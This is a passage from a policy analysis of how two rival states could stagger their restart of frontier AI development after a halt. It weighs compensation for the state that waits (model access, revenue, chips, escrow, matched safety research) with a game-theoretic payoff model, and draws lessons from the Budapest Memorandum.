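| 1 | Shorter interval, with an automatic second restart | Large at the normal pace, small if research accelerates sharply | As soon as the treaty takes effect |
| 2 | Capability ceiling on the first state | Large, even with acceleration, if tests are honest | One to two years |
| 3 | Shared ceiling that both states raise together | Largest, because neither state has to wait | Two years or more |
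| 4 | Limits on training runs and research compute | Moderate | Months for a crude version |
| 5 | Automatic stop | Small until testing improves | One to two years |
| 6 | Power to disable each other's data centres | Large only if both states believe the threat | Several years, since it needs new sites and chips |

Inspection is missing from the ranking because its effect depends on what it enforces. Inspectors would reassure the waiting state if they could show that its rival was keeping to a ceiling. If the rival had no ceiling, inspectors would show the waiting state exactly how far behind it was falling, which could make it more likely to defect.

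Shared ceilings would rank first if they were available sooner. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. That fits the slow progress on verification. A three-month interval and a fixed limit on the size of training runs would be a modest start. At the normal pace of research, this would let the first state gain only about six weeks of progress before its rival could restart.

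## Reassurances that compensate the waiting state

Even a three-month wait requires the waiting state to give something up, and its government may refuse to do so without compensation. The first state could offer money, chips, access to its models, joint research, a firm restart date or a promise of security. Such an offer makes waiting more attractive only if the waiting state expects to receive it and keep it. The waiting state's government therefore needs to know how large the offer is, when each part would arrive and whether the first state could take it back.

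### What the first state could offer

Most writing about sharing the benefits of AI is not about rivals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. It focuses mainly on poorer countries. Its one paragraph on rivals suggests that a United States with an extremely dominant position might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic interests were safe.

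| Offer | When it arrives | Can the giver take it back? | Intended recipients in existing proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to new models | As soon as they are released | Yes, at once, unless it has published the model files | Mostly poorer countries and partners |
| Share of revenue | Usually after the profits do | Future payments, but not past ones | Mostly poorer countries |
| Chips or data centres on the waiting state's territory | After months or years | Hard to remove, though the giver may be able to switch them off | Allies and partners |
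| Joint safety research | Throughout the halt and the wait | Not what the other side has already learned | Rivals as well as allies |
| Guaranteed restart date | At the end of the wait | Yes, if it is strong enough to ignore the treaty | Rivals |
| Security guarantee | On signature | Yes | Mostly allies |

#### Models, money and chips

Access to models is the quickest benefit to deliver. At the start of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China. If the United States were the first state, it could begin by lifting that restriction. Chinese hospitals and software companies could then use the new models during the wait, and the American lead would harm China's economy less. But the models would run on American servers, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign providers can restrict, degrade or end their service. A country that reorganises its offices around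 a foreign model and then loses access may be worse off than if it had never had it.

The first state also has reason to be cautious, because the waiting state could train its own models on answers from the first state's models. Dennis and colleagues cite research on AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap and improves the follower's chance of winning, which tempts it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The first state could offer models one generation behind its best, or models that do a single job such as medical diagnosis. Either option would give away less but be worth less to the waiting state.

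Money is a more flexible form of compensation. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a threshold such as a substantial fraction of world output. No company is likely to reach that threshold during a twelve-month head start. A share of revenue would pay out sooner, but the amount would be small. Even if the United States went first and gave China all of the $50 billion in extra sales estimated earlier, China would receive only about 0.25% of its annual output. Governments also have a poor record of sending money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

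Chips take longer to deliver and are harder to remove. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes recent agreements that combine Saudi and Emirati money with American technology to build large AI facilities. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends offering partners data centres in their own countries, with hardware that protects their data while the chips process it. Under Plan A, other countries that follow the rules get data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture", because no country besides the United States and China could do much with AI anyway.

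Giving chips to the waiting state is riskier. The chips would make waiting more attractive, but they would also help that state catch up faster if it cheated. The first state could limit the chips to running existing models, or keep a means of switching them off.

#### Jointly owned projects

If the two rivals built frontier AI together, neither would have to go second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that could train frontier models for broadly shared benefit. The Frontier AI Collaborative described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would buy or build AI systems and distribute access to them. Its main purpose is to reach people the market serves badly, but the paper speculates that an ambitious version could also reduce instability among competing states.

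The United States and China are the likely parties to a staggered resumption, but other proposals leave out one or both of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized powers to build frontier AI without the United States or China.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) comes closest to addressing the waiting state's problem. It proposes a treaty-based project that would share benefits under its rules and give influence to states "which would otherwise be sidelined in a technology race". However, the project would select researchers partly through security checks, which a rival's scientists might well fail. If those scientists could not see the sensitive work, their government would have little more than a claim on future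 benefits.

An agreement could also penalize states that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This makes waiting look better by making refusal worse, which may persuade a state to sign but gives the waiting state little reason to trust its rival.

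### How much compensation would be enough

Gan's agreement game gives a rough idea of the amount. In the earlier example, the waiting state expects 40% of control over AI if it complies, which gives it a payoff of 2.14. A race is worth 1.0 to it and an unanswered breakout 3.2. Suppose the first state adds a benefit worth *b*, which the waiting state receives only while it complies. This extension is not Gan's, and it uses the same invented values. The waiting state will cooperate if

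27 × ln[2.2 / (1.14 + b)] ≤ w × (1.14 + b)

where *w* is the response window in months. The 2.2 is how much better a breakout is than a race, and the 1.14 is how much better compliance is before any payment.

At the start of the halt, the window is 12 months and the smallest sufficient compensation is about 0.12. One percentage point of control is worth 0.036 in this example, so the compensation is worth about three extra points.

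Without a payment from the first state, inspections strict enough to deter cheating would cost the waiting state 0.34 more than it gains from cooperating. The payment raises that gain. It also makes cheating less attractive, because a state that cheats loses the payment, so inspections can be less strict. With a payment of 0.12, the cost of inspections and the gain from cooperating are both 1.26. If the waiting state could keep the payment after cheating, the payment would not deter it, and the first state would have to pay the full 0.34.

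| Month of the halt | Response window | Payment needed | First state's payoff after the payment and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.12 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.43 | 0.85 |

The required payment rises as both states add chips, because the added chips shorten the response window. Inspections then have to be more thorough and cost more, so the waiting state needs a larger payment to accept them. A fixed payment just large enough on the first day would soon be too small, even if neither state had cheated.

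The last column shows whether the first state would still want to compensate the waiting state. The first state expects 60% of control, which makes cooperation worth 2.86 before costs, and it can get 1.0 by racing. After month 18.9, racing is the better choice. Support for the halt ends at the same point if both states expect equal shares, so compensation can undo the damage done by an unequal order but can't make the halt last longer than it would under an equal order.

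This limit assumes that the giver of a benefit loses as much as the receiver gains, but with some benefits the giver loses much less. A new medicine, for example, is just as useful to the first state after it shares the formula.

The calculation covers the halt itself. After the first state restarts, a waiting state that expects to end up with no control would need compensation of at least 0.4 to keep waiting, because a race is worth that much more to it than waiting. It would also have the least reason to believe that the first state would keep compensating it.

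### Matched safety research

Safety research can benefit both states. In Gan's main example, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Gan supposes that both states commit to the same safety research during the halt and that inspectors verify it. Either state would return to its own programme if the agreement broke down.

In Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt, matching safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, where the assumed chance under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and reduces the shortest workable response window from 6.9 months to 5.4. Support for the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The gain disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by about 27%.

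Gan does not apply the same cut to the 40% example, but doing so reduces the necessary payment from 0.12 to about 0.03 at the start and from 0.27 to 0.18 at month 12. The first state could therefore replace most of its early payment with research that also protects its own population.

The result depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start of the halt carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the game. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation then has support only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also assumes that safety research does not make AI more capable. If it did, the two states would also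 be helping each other's weapons programmes.

Rivals have shared safety information before. The United States gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space, as Dennis and colleagues note. In AI, leading American and Chinese scientists already meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Matched research would require much more than meetings, because each government would have to let inspectors see how much work its scientists were doing.

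### Why a promise to share loses value

The commitment problem also applies to promised payments, because the first state has less reason to keep paying as it grows stronger. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable if they stop. A waiting state would be in that position if it let its own AI companies shrink because it could use its rival's models.

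#### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The memorandum contained no penalties for violations and obliged nobody to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a military commitment like the one NATO members have.

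Ukraine also received reactor fuel. Under a separate January 1994 statement, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads to Russia. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help pay for this. Because the two countries exchanged fuel and warheads in stages, neither had to hand over everything before receiving something in return. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

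Russia broke its promises by annexing Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations the memorandum provided for, but Russia's foreign minister declined to take part. Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's change of government had created a new state to which Russia had no obligations. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and aid but did not send troops, which the memorandum did not require them to do. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

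By then the fuel had long since served its purpose, but the promise was worthless. Russia did refrain from seizing Ukrainian territory for almost 20 years, far longer than any head start under discussion, but that is less reassuring than it seems because AI could change the balance of power within months. A waiting state would be less exposed than Ukraine was, since it would keep its weapons and chips and give up only time. But no ally could protect the United States or China, so whichever one waited would depend on a promise from the state it feared.

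Governments could make such a promise harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the American president to consult Congress before using force against another state. They warn that the wording matters. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An automated attack that ended within hours would meet neither condition.

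### Three ways to make an offer credible

#### Payment in advance

A waiting state that has already been paid does not have to trust the first state to pay. But the payment is weak evidence of the first state's intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate its rival would also pay to keep the rival calm, and would have even more to gain.

Advance payment is also expensive because it does nothing to deter the waiting state from cheating. In the 40% example, the amount needed at the start is 0.34 instead of 0.12. For an agreement in month 12, it is 0.92 instead of 0.27, which is more than the first state would be willing to pay.

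Monthly instalments would avoid much of this cost. The waiting state would lose its future payments if it cheated, and the first state could withhold at most one instalment before the waiting state noticed. As with the warheads and fuel, each side could check the other's last delivery before making its next one.

#### Assets held by a third party

In an escrow arrangement, the first state would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promises. Hostile governments have used escrow before. In January 1981, the United States transferred about $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The money became available once Iran had released 52 American hostages. That exchange took a day, but a staggered resumption would take months, and one side would grow stronger throughout.

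Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with using escrow for AI. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the first state can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Like any penalty, the deposit matters less as the first state grows richer. A sufficiently powerful state might also take its property back.

Chips have been suggested as a promising deposit. The first state could place many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and keep using them remotely, so the host country would never have to return them. If the first state broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips, but few countries would be willing to do this to a superpower.

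The deposit would also have to be large. In the 40% example, a first state that refused to let its rival restart and took full control would gain up to 1.6 units, over ten times the payment of 0.12. Few governments would deposit that much, so escrow is better suited to securing smaller promises, such as a fixed penalty for each month the first state delays its rival's restart.

#### Shared ownership

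Shares in the first state's AI companies would solve one of these problems, because their value would rise with the companies' profits. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that could buy shares throughout the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. But the first state could freeze the shares, because they would exist under its laws. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves within days of the 2022 invasion.

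Voting rights could fail in a similar way. A critical essay on Plan A, *AI 2040*, objects that a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide which training practices were unsafe. The waiting state's vote would then count for less as its rival pulled ahead. Fixed votes and staff inside the project would protect it better. The strongest protection would be a copy of each new model's files, stored on its own territory, because nobody could take back the knowledge of how to run the model. But the first state would give away most of its lead by handing over those files.

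Instalments and matched safety research look the most practical for a wait of up to a year. Neither needs a new institution as ambitious as a joint laboratory, and the waiting state would soon notice if either stopped.

### Judging an offer from the waiting state's side

A government that has to decide whether to wait could put these questions to its negotiators:

1. If the first state stopped paying on the day it restarted, what would the waiting state still have? Goods already delivered and methods already learned count in full. Promises and access to models on foreign servers count for much less.
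2. Would waiting still be better than racing if the first state delivered nothing more? If not, the offer depends on trust at the point where trust is weakest.
3. Do the payments rise as both countries add chips? An amount that is enough in the first month may be less than half of what is needed a year later.
4. Who decides whether the waiting state has cheated? If the first state can stop payments on its own accusation, it can end them whenever it likes.
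5. Can the waiting state restart on the agreed date without anyone's permission, and does the first state lose something for every month it obstructs this?
6. What would the first state forfeit by breaking its word, and would that still matter to it after a year of very rapid progress?
7. Could the country that holds any deposit refuse a demand from the first state to return it?
8. Does accepting the offer weaken the waiting state's ability to resume? A deal that leads its best training teams to leave, or closes its own AI companies, could cost more than the payments are worth.
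9. What does the security promise oblige anyone to do, and who would do it? If the answer is only to consult, it is no stronger than the one Ukraine received.
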